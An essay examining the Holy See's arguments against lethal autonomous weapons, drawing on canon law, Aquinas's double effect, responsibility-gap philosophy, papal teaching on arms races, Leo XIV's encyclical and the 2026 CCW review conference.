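The mission's 2015 paper answered the excuse that a machine malfunctioned by quoting a "classical maxim" that whoever makes another do something is in the same position as if he had done it himself. The paper gave no source, but the maxim is Rule 72 of the 88 legal rules that Pope Boniface VIII issued in 1298. Peters (2022) translates these rules with a modern commentary in *The Rules of Canon Law by Vittorio Bartoccetti*. The 1917 Code of Canon Law drew on Rule 72 twenty times, more than on any of the other rules.

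The maxim was an apt choice, but it supports the mission's argument less than the mission wanted. Boniface was thinking of people who act through other people, and a machine is not a person. If the aircraft is only a tool, the attack is the commander's own act without any special rule, just as firing a rifle would be. The maxim also doesn't settle whether a principal is responsible when his agent does something he never asked for. A man who sends his servant to collect a debt has not obviously ordered the robbery that the servant commits on the way. The commander will again plead malfunction, saying that he ordered an attack on mortars and the machine did something else.

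Defenders of autonomous weapons could also quote Rule 68 from the same list, which says that a person can do through another whatever he can do himself. They could argue that a commander who may lawfully kill a mortar crew may also do so through a machine. The mission would have to reply that some acts cannot be delegated, and the maxim about responsibility does not support that claim.

### Double effect and the commander's intention

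Tomasi tied responsibility to intention. In his 2015 speech, he appealed to the principle of double effect, under which a person must intend the good results of an act and not the bad ones. He said that nothing in the robots or computers of the time corresponded easily to intention.

The principle goes back to the *Summa Theologiae* (II-II, question 64, article 7), where Aquinas asks whether a man may kill in self-defence. He answers that one act can have two effects, of which the person intends only one, and that an act's moral character comes from what the person intends. The defender intends to save his life, and the attacker's death lies outside that intention. He must still use no more force than he needs. The Catechism of the Catholic Church quotes this passage in paragraph 2263 to explain why legitimate defence is no exception to the ban on murder.

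The four conditions now in use are a later formulation. The Jesuit theologian Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect*, gives them as follows:

- the act itself must be good or at least indifferent;
- the person must intend the good effect and not the bad one;
- the bad effect must not be the means to the good one;
- there must be a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

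Interpreters disagree about whether Aquinas held this principle. Vicente Alonso, another Jesuit, argued in 1937 that Aquinas allowed the defender to choose the attacker's death as a means, provided it was not the final goal. The principle's third condition forbids this. Mangan thought the traditional reading more reasonable. The dispute does little to weaken Tomasi's case, because he needs only the modern principle.

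The conditions suit a commander who bombs a real mortar and foresees that neighbours will die. They fit the attack on the house less well, because there was no mortar on the roof and so no good effect to set against the deaths. The act to assess is the commander's earlier decision to release the weapon, knowing that it might make mistakes. Sending it against mortar crews is at least indifferent in itself, unless handing over the decision to kill is already wrong. He intended to stop the mortars, and the family's deaths did not help him do that, so they were not his means. Whether he was permitted to release the weapon then depends on whether he had a grave enough reason to accept the risk, and the careless commander did not.

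Article 8 of the same question fits the case better, though neither Tomasi nor the mission cited it. There Aquinas asks whether someone who kills by chance is guilty of murder. He answers that a man who is doing something lawful and takes due care is not guilty, but one who fails to take due care "does not escape being guilty of murder" if somebody dies. On this account, neither the malfunction nor good intentions excuse a careless commander, while a careful one is innocent and the deaths are a terrible accident.

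Weiss (2017) reads Aquinas much more strictly, as forbidding any act that foreseeably causes the death of innocent people, whether or not one intends it. That reading would condemn anyone who released the aircraft, with its known rate of error, over an inhabited town. It would also condemn most modern bombing, so a diplomat who wanted a ban on one kind of weapon could not easily have used it.

An autonomous weapon's lack of intention is no more troubling than a missile's, because in both cases the commander's intention is the one that counts. Aquinas supports this view. He allows intentional killing only to people with public authority who act for the common good, such as soldiers, and a machine has no such authority.

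Tomasi has a better point about proportion. A pilot who bombs a known mortar can first ask how many people live next door. The commander in the example had to judge proportion in advance for every attack the aircraft might make in three hours, without knowing which houses it would hit. Confining the weapon to empty fields would make this judgment easier, but then it could not attack the mortars, which were in the town.

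### Philosophers on the responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias coined the phrase "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that people are normally responsible only for what they can foresee and control, and that a machine that learns from experience may act in ways neither its maker nor its operator could predict. Robert Sparrow applied this argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). The programmer may not be to blame if he warned users about the weapon's limits, or if the weapon learned something he never taught it. The commander gives the order but does not determine which target the weapon chooses, and the machine cannot suffer punishment. Sparrow held that a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

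Tomasi's 2014 "vacuum" resembles this argument, but in 2015 he rejected one of its premises by saying that the authority remains responsible. Several philosophers also reject the argument. Johannes Himmelreich (2019) denied that commanders lack control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm, and argued that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), thought that Sparrow was asking the wrong question. Engineers build bridges to an agreed safety standard, and a bridge that meets it may still fall down without anyone being to blame. For weapons, they argued, the question is whether regulators set a standard that shares the risks of war fairly, especially with civilians. Daniel Tigard went further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that holding someone responsible covers many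 practices, including asking for explanations and correcting future behaviour, and that these can continue when no single person deserves blame.

Recent critics have returned to the decision to launch. According to *The Start Button Problem* (2025), the commander in Sparrow's case chose to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might err, so we can blame him. Wood (2024) likewise argued in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* that some human will almost always be plainly responsible for deploying a weapon and for what follows. They are right about a careless commander, but foreseeing a possible error is not enough to make a careful one blameworthy. Surgeons and bus drivers can also foresee that they might kill someone, and we do not blame them for every death.

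Another proposal is that somebody should accept responsibility beforehand. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, call this "blank check" responsibility and would give it to a person of high standing. In 2022 Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard suggested something similar, a "moral gambit", which *A Moral Bind?* (2023) discusses. A general who signed such an undertaking could owe the family an apology and compensation, and might lose his post. But signing could not make him guilty, because in Aquinas's terms guilt depends on what he willed or neglected.

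The law is less severe than Aquinas on the careless commander. The International Criminal Court's statute punishes people who intentionally direct attacks against civilians, and he did not intend to attack them. Prosecutors might try command responsibility, which Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, convicted for failing to prevent his troops' atrocities. But a machine cannot commit a crime, so there is none for the commander to prevent. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* adds that a weapon acting at machine speed may give the commander no warning before the harm occurs. The state is still responsible for what its armed forces do and may have to compensate the survivors, but that puts nobody on trial. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable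 Accountability Gaps*, disputes that gaps for mistaken attacks are unavoidable, and legislators could narrow this one by punishing recklessness.

Much of the disagreement comes from using "responsibility" to mean several things. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four responsibility gaps in 2021, and *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) sets them out in a table. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision, no public explanation from the authorities, or nobody with enough awareness, ability or motivation to prevent the harm. Even if the commander was careful and nobody is to blame, the survivors can still ask why the aircraft targeted their roof, and perhaps no one could tell them. Tomasi's 2015 argument mainly concerns the third and fourth gaps. Officials who expect to avoid giving a public account have less reason to prevent the next attack.

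*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises John Danaher's argument that responsibility gaps can be welcome when they spare people the burden of a tragic choice. The mission's 2015 paper takes the opposite view, calling it "intrinsically human to take responsibility for one's actions". On this view, an officer who leaves such a choice to a machine has given up part of what makes his work more than a technical procedure.

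### Weapons that nobody completely controls

In its 2015 paper, the mission called it "fundamentally immoral" to use a weapon without complete control over it. This objection would apply even if an honest commander confessed everything. Users would need an assurance that the weapon will never do what they have forbidden, and the mission thought bugs, hacking and "logical limitations" known from the theory of algorithms made such an assurance impossible.

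The paper does not name these limitations, but it presumably means results that build on Alan Turing's work of 1936. Mathematicians have proved that no single procedure can examine every possible program and correctly report whether it will ever do a given thing. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program, especially if they write it with the proof in mind, and they have done so for the core of an operating system. The theorem therefore gives no special reason to think that a weapon's software cannot be verified.

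To prove that the aircraft will never attack civilians, someone would first have to define "civilian" in terms of what its cameras record. Nobody knows how to do that. A proof that the software follows its instructions perfectly would not help the family if those instructions did not distinguish a stovepipe from a mortar.

The demand for complete control is also too strong, since even gunners cannot say exactly where each artillery shell will land. Lambert's *The Humanization of Robots* distinguishes three kinds of machine. An automatic machine gives a fixed response to a known stimulus. An autonomous one may be like a tossed coin, where we know all the possible results but not which will occur. An "innovative" machine can learn or rewrite its own program without supervision, so people no longer know even the range of things it might do. Artillery resembles the coin, because gunners have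 tables showing how widely their shells spread. If control means knowing the range of possible results, the argument can rule out innovative weapons without ruling out artillery.

The argument from unpredictability does not easily explain the Holy See's support for a total ban on anti-personnel mines. A mine works predictably, exploding when someone steps on it, but nobody can predict who that will be. The danger depends on the place as much as on the device, and the same is true of shells. Tomasi seems to have recognized this, because in November 2014 he asked the CCW to take up the use of explosive weapons in populated areas as well.

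### The three tests and the ban

The mission's 2016 paper took account of the place. It called human control of a partly autonomous robot "significant" if the robot passes three tests together:

- **Supervision:** a person can switch off the autonomous mode at any time.
- **Predictable behaviour:** people know everything the robot might do, even if they cannot say what it will do at a given moment.
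- **A known environment:** people know the boundaries of the area, the persons and goods inside it, and all the likely events there.

The aircraft in the example failed the first test when the enemy jammed the link. Whether it passed the second is harder to judge. It could only attack or hold its fire, but nobody could list all the things it might see that would make it attack. It failed the third from the start, because no commander knows who is in every house of a town.

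A strict reading of the third test would exclude every inhabited place on earth. A warship's anti-missile gun might pass on the open sea if an officer were watching, but even that supervision may not be enough. In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a returning British Tornado, killing both airmen, after the system classified the aircraft as a missile. The battery's human crew had very little time to question the classification.

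The mission's 2015 paper proposed that governments prohibit systems that have lethal capacity and can also escape effective human control. Tomasi told the experts that the prohibition was "not so much concerned with the autonomy of these systems" as with this combination. It would therefore not cover every autonomous weapon, but it would cover an automatic weapon that its users might lose control of. It would not apply to an unarmed robot, however independent. The paper also suggested prohibiting research that develops the banned systems.

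The mission gave three grounds for the ban: responsibility would disappear from view, war would become even more inhuman, and political leaders, dazzled by fast machines, might end up deciding "not to decide anymore". It also used an unusual definition of an autonomous weapon, as one that behaves in ways its user has neither foreseen nor prescribed. Such a weapon is by definition outside its user's control, so the ban would always cover it.

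The ban's effect is less clear for an armed aircraft that chooses its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it at any moment. If the operator's control is effective, the 2015 wording seems to permit the weapon, even though a machine selects the people who die. That is hard to reconcile with Tomasi's 2014 statement that humans must not be "taken out of the loop". The 2016 paper did not settle the matter, because it asked the CCW to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons outright but defined them as weapons that identify, select and attack a target "without human supervision".

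## The race to acquire such machines: disarmament and just war

The ban Tomasi wanted would require governments to give up a weapon that their rivals might build anyway. He anticipated this objection in May 2014, when he told the experts that governments might defend building autonomous weapons by arguing that "if we don't develop this technology, someone else will". A government can accept that reasoning even if it dislikes the weapons as much as he did.

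### "Someone else will"

In the speech, which Vatican Radio published, Tomasi replied that small states and armed groups probably could not develop complex autonomous weapons, but that once large states had them, copying them would not be very hard. The inventor of a weapon gains only a temporary advantage, and afterwards everyone has to live with it.

Most military inventions give only a temporary advantage, but that doesn't give any single country a reason to hold back. Two rivals might each most want to be the only one with the weapon and least want to be the only one without it, and both might prefer that neither had it than that both did. Each then does better by building, whatever it expects the other to do, so both build and end up worse off than if both had abstained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the advantage is temporary, as Tomasi argues, being first is less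 attractive, but being last is just as dangerous. To avoid this outcome, the rivals need an agreement that binds them both, and Tomasi did ask for a "multilateral approach".

A Catholic moralist could answer more bluntly that nobody may do wrong merely because somebody else would otherwise do it. Tomasi did not say this, and it would support his case only if the weapons were wrong in themselves, which he had not shown. If they are only dangerous, a government may properly consider what other countries will do.

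His mission discussed the economics of robotic weapons in its 2015 paper, which de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi reprint. It expected rich countries to gain most from these weapons and to find it easy to violate the airspace of countries without them. It also expected an arms race to take money from health and education. Because civilian robotics often runs ahead of military robotics, the mission thought companies might push armies into adopting machines they did not need. In 2016 it added an argument from Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It argued that when technology improves this fast, no balance of forces lasts, because each side can hope the next improvement will put it ahead.

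The mission also predicted that armed robots would become cheap and spread quickly, even to terrorists. This is in some tension with its prediction about inequality, because cheap weapons can help the weak. In Ukraine, small drones have helped the poorer side hold off the richer one. The complaint about wasted money is also weaker for a drone that costs a few hundred dollars than for a bomber, although governments can still spend a great deal on such drones if they buy enough.

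### When war costs the attacker less

Tomasi accepted that a government may legitimately try to protect its own soldiers, but he worried about what happens when it succeeds. With "no casualties or tales of horror from one side", leaders risk less political damage at home by going to war, and they lose a reason to hesitate. The mission added in 2015 that small surveillance robots might cross borders more often during a crisis and provoke a counter-attack, and a war could start before either government had decided on one.

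Antoine Abi Ghanem and Stefano Saldi, two members of the mission, rejected the hope that robots will fight other robots and spare everyone else. In their editorial to the 2017 volume, they argued that each side in a war looks for the other's weak point, which is always human life, especially the lives of civilians, so an army that is losing the battle between machines will attack people.

Recent history gives Tomasi some support. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that its air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities" under the law that limits how long a president can fight without congressional approval. It argued this partly on the grounds that no American ground troops were involved and that the Libyans could barely shoot back. Pilots flew many of those missions, so autonomy would only extend an existing effect. James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke ran experiments on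 American opinion for *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018) and found that drones affected support for military action, though in more complicated ways than critics had assumed.

Fear of casualties also prevents justified interventions, which is a difficulty for Tomasi. After eighteen American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in 1993, the United States was very reluctant to send troops to Rwanda, where the genocide began six months later. Tomasi himself wanted governments to act against Islamic State, which he said was committing genocide. In March 2015 he told Crux, an American Catholic news site, that a coalition should try everything to reach a political settlement over the group, but that if this failed "the use of force will be necessary". To defend fear of casualties as a deterrent in general, he would have to think that governments start more unjust wars than they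 avoid just ones. That is probably right, but he did not argue for it.

### What the popes and the Council taught about arms races

The 2015 paper's only papal footnote cites *Pacem in Terris*, the encyclical on peace that John XXIII published in April 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis. The mission quoted John's statement that a society founded only on power has nothing human about it. It gave the reference as number 17, though the sentence is in paragraph 34 of the Vatican's English text. That paragraph is about freedom within a society, where people should act from conviction and not under constant pressure. The mission applied the sentence to states that build weapons to feel powerful.

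John had written about arms races much more directly, in paragraphs the mission did not cite. He wrote that when one country arms, others feel they must too, and that when one has atomic weapons, others consider themselves justified in making them (110). Tomasi would quote this reasoning half a century later. John also complained that spending on arms burdened rich countries and deprived poor ones of help (109), and he feared that "some chance and unforeseen circumstance" might start a war nobody wanted (111).

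He asked governments to reduce their stocks together, ban nuclear weapons and agree on an effective system for checking one another (112). He thought even this would fail unless disarmament reached "men's very souls", because lasting peace depends on mutual trust and cannot come from equal armaments (113). He added that in the atomic age it "no longer makes sense" to regard war as a fit way to repair a violation of justice (127), whereas Aquinas had thought it could be one.

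The Second Vatican Council took up the subject two years later in *Gaudium et Spes*. It condemned any act of war aimed indiscriminately at the destruction of whole cities (80). It acknowledged that many people thought weapons stockpiles deterred attack and kept "peace of a sort", but it called the arms race "an utterly treacherous trap for humanity" that injures the poor intolerably (81). The line the mission quoted in 2016, about peace born of mutual trust between nations, comes from section 82, although the mission cited 81. In the rest of that sentence, the Council calls for disarmament "not unilaterally indeed", but at an equal pace, by agreement and with workable safeguards. The Council also held that governments keep their right of legitimate defence until an international authority is strong enough to protect countries (79).

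The mission also quoted Paul VI's speech to the United Nations of 4 October 1965, where he said that modern weapons cause nightmares and distrust and consume enormous sums even before they kill anyone. The mission ended its quotation just before Paul said that defensive arms will, "alas," be necessary as long as human beings remain weak, changeable and even wicked. A government that wants autonomous weapons to guard its border could quote the same speech in support.

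### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Abi Ghanem and Saldi expected a race in autonomous weapons to be faster and much harder to control than the nuclear one. The mission's 2016 paper treated both as products of the same fruitless logic, and pointed out that sophisticated weapons do not stop terrorists who use crude methods and are willing to die. (That last point proves less than the mission thought. By 2019 local troops with a great deal of sophisticated air support had taken back all of Islamic State's territory, even if they had not brought peace.)

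The comparison works well for the competition, since John XXIII's paragraph 110 would need hardly any changes to describe autonomous weapons. It also works for accidents, because John's fear of an unforeseen circumstance is more pressing when machines on both sides react to each other faster than officers can follow.

The comparison with nuclear weapons gives weak support to the moral objection to autonomous weapons. The Council condemned the destruction of cities, which large nuclear weapons cause, whereas an autonomous weapon might hit a single vehicle. Governments have also kept nuclear weapons for eighty years mainly for deterrence, but they would buy autonomous weapons for regular use. Nuclear deterrence therefore gives little guidance on how restrained governments would be with autonomous weapons.

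The greatest practical difference from nuclear weapons is that limits on autonomous weapons are harder to verify. Inspectors can count missiles and measure enriched uranium, and instruments can detect a nuclear test from across the world. The difference between an aircraft that needs an operator's approval to fire and one that doesn't may be a software setting, which its owner could change after the inspectors leave. John XXIII and the Council both made mutual checks part of disarmament, and that condition is very hard to meet for these weapons.

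### The precedent of blinding lasers

In 2014 Tomasi offered a different precedent, the CCW's protocol on blinding laser weapons, which prohibits lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Governments adopted it in October 1995, before any army regularly used such weapons, though a Chinese company was already offering one for sale. Jurkovič made the same point about timing in April 2016. He said most bans had followed "grave human tragedies", and his examples included landmines, cluster munitions and chemical weapons.

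The protocol proves that governments can ban a weapon in time, but they gave up little by agreeing to it. Armies kept the lasers they valued, such as those that measure distances and guide bombs, and the protocol does not cover blindness that these lasers cause incidentally. Autonomy is useful in almost every kind of weapon, and the armies furthest ahead expect a lot from it. A ban on something that the great powers badly wanted would be a closer parallel, but there are few such bans.

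### Is just war theory "outdated"?

Tomasi's concern about war becoming too easy assumes that only some reasons for going to war are good enough. The Church has traditionally used just war theory to judge these reasons, but popes have become steadily less comfortable with it. A month after Tomasi's interview on Islamic State, his mission warned that people had used the theory to justify immoral conflicts. Francis went further in his encyclical *Fratelli Tutti* (2020). In paragraph 258 he observed that leaders had claimed a justification for every war of recent decades, and concluded that it is now "very difficult" to invoke the criteria of earlier centuries. In a footnote he described Augustine's concept of just war as one "that we no longer uphold in our own day".

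In May 2026, Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in 2025, published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which is mainly about artificial intelligence. In paragraph 192 he calls just war theory "outdated" and says people have too often used it to defend wars of every sort, but he upholds "the right to self-defense in the strictest sense". He recommends dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness as better tools. According to Catholic News Service's *Encyclical* (2026), he also sets out criteria for war in an age of automation, including a clear chain of responsibility and a "moral timeframe for making judgments" when machines speed up decisions.

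In paragraph 197 of his encyclical, reproduced by CCJR (2026), an American network of centres for Jewish-Christian relations, Leo comes very close to Tomasi's argument. He writes that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible" and less subject to human control, which violates the principle that force must be a last resort in legitimate self-defence. He asks for strict ethical limits on military AI, partly to avoid an arms race. The encyclical gives much greater authority to a warning Tomasi made as a diplomat.

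But last resort is itself one of the just war conditions, as Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?* points out in reply to those who think Leo has repudiated the theory. It says the philosophers Gregory Reichberg and Edward Feser share its view. Anna Rowlands, a theologian at Durham University, told Catholic News Service that the Church had not rejected the tradition, and that Leo had recently drawn on it himself over the conflict with Iran. She thinks he wants "just war theory plus".

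Others take the sentence at its word. Word on Fire's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* objects that Leo, who belongs to the Augustinian order, seems to be stepping away from Augustine and from almost two thousand years of Church history. Cardinal Michael Czerny, presenting the encyclical in Sofia in November, also said that the pope considers the theory superseded, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), though he was not complaining. (The Spanish word in the report, *superada*, can mean "surpassed" as well as "outdated", which leaves room for Rowlands's reading.)

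Politics explains some of the sharpness. America Magazine (2026) notes that Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson both brought up just war theory in response to Leo's remarks against those who launch bombs. Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago told Reuters that the pope's concern is with leaders who use the theory to justify going to war (The Express Tribune, 2026).

Both paragraphs are best read as saying that the old criteria can still be used to condemn a war but are no longer enough to authorise one. This is less of a break than it sounds, since John XXIII had already in 1963 rejected war as a way of righting wrongs. The reading does create a problem for Tomasi's position on Islamic State. Iraq had asked for help against an invader, so helping it was a form of defence, but a rescue inside a country whose government objects would be hard to describe as self-defence "in the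 strictest sense".

Tomasi's arguments about the weapons themselves still hold. Leo criticises leaders who justify going to war, but he does not challenge the rules of distinction and proportionality in attack, which are also treaty law that an encyclical cannot repeal. Double effect is even more secure, because Aquinas's account of it begins with a man defending his own life, and Leo expressly keeps self-defence. If the Church did abandon these principles, Tomasi's mission would lose much of its case, which relied on the claim that machines cannot apply them.

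### The review conference of November 2026

In May 2025 the Holy See Mission (2025) in New York supported a legally binding ban by 2026. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva in November 2026, was the obvious chance to start on one. Silverman (2026) reports in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* that on 30 October Leo wrote on X that AI "must be disarmed" and encouraged the states meeting there to act. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had already issued a joint appeal in August against weapons "that make it easier to wage war", so secular leaders now also make Tomasi's point about the threshold for war.

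The Holy See submitted a new working paper to the conference. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes its warning that "unforeseen interactions between algorithms of opposing factions" could cause rapid and uncontrollable escalation. The Holy See asked for a moratorium on developing and using the weapons. According to InfoVaticana, it also wanted a binding treaty to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, and it stayed out of the argument over just war theory.

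The Holy See's proposed ban would cover lethal autonomous weapons that target human beings, including soldiers, and those "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties". This is clearer than the mission's 2015 proposal, which depended on whether a weapon might escape effective control. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles over an empty sea could remain legal. The clause on accidents is also stricter than the legal rule of proportionality, which permits some expected civilian deaths.

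The conference ended on 21 November without a treaty. Governments promised further talks to develop new rules within two years but left open whether the rules would be legally binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). One diplomat who favoured new law called the result "disappointing" but said it could have been much worse. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes the reluctant countries as those that have the technology. Because the CCW decides by consensus, the countries that would lead an arms race can block a treaty to stop it.

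### The case against a ban

The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman made the opposing case in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They argued that weapons become autonomous gradually, with no clear point at which to ban them. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks by any weapon, and governments can develop more detailed standards as the technology matures. A ban, they argued, would be hard to enforce and might deprive armies of machines that would harm fewer civilians. The United States took a similar view in Geneva in 2018, when it submitted a paper on the humanitarian benefits of autonomy in weapons.

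The claim that existing law suffices is strongest for a single attack. It is much weaker against Tomasi's argument about an arms race, because a war could start too easily even if every attack in it were lawful. The rules on distinction and proportionality do not limit how many of these machines a country builds or how quickly its neighbours respond. The UN Charter forbids aggression, but Tomasi worried that leaders would become readier to find a legal excuse for war.

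The enforcement problem is harder to dismiss. The treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which governments negotiated outside the CCW, never included the United States, Russia or China. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025 and has since left the mine treaty, along with Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland. All five border Russia, and their governments thought it too dangerous to give up a weapon that Russia still had. Defenders of bans can point out that most of the world still keeps to both treaties, and that even countries outside a treaty may come to regard a weapon as shameful, though this would do little to reassure a country whose neighbour did not.

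Catholic teaching partly supports the sceptics, since the Council rejected one-sided disarmament and asked for safeguards. Neither of the mission's papers explained how inspectors could check a weapon's software. The Holy See came closest to an answer in 2021, when it proposed an international organisation to oversee artificial intelligence. InfoVaticana says it revived the proposal in the November paper. Such a body would need access to some of the most secret military code, most of which belongs to the governments that opposed binding rules.
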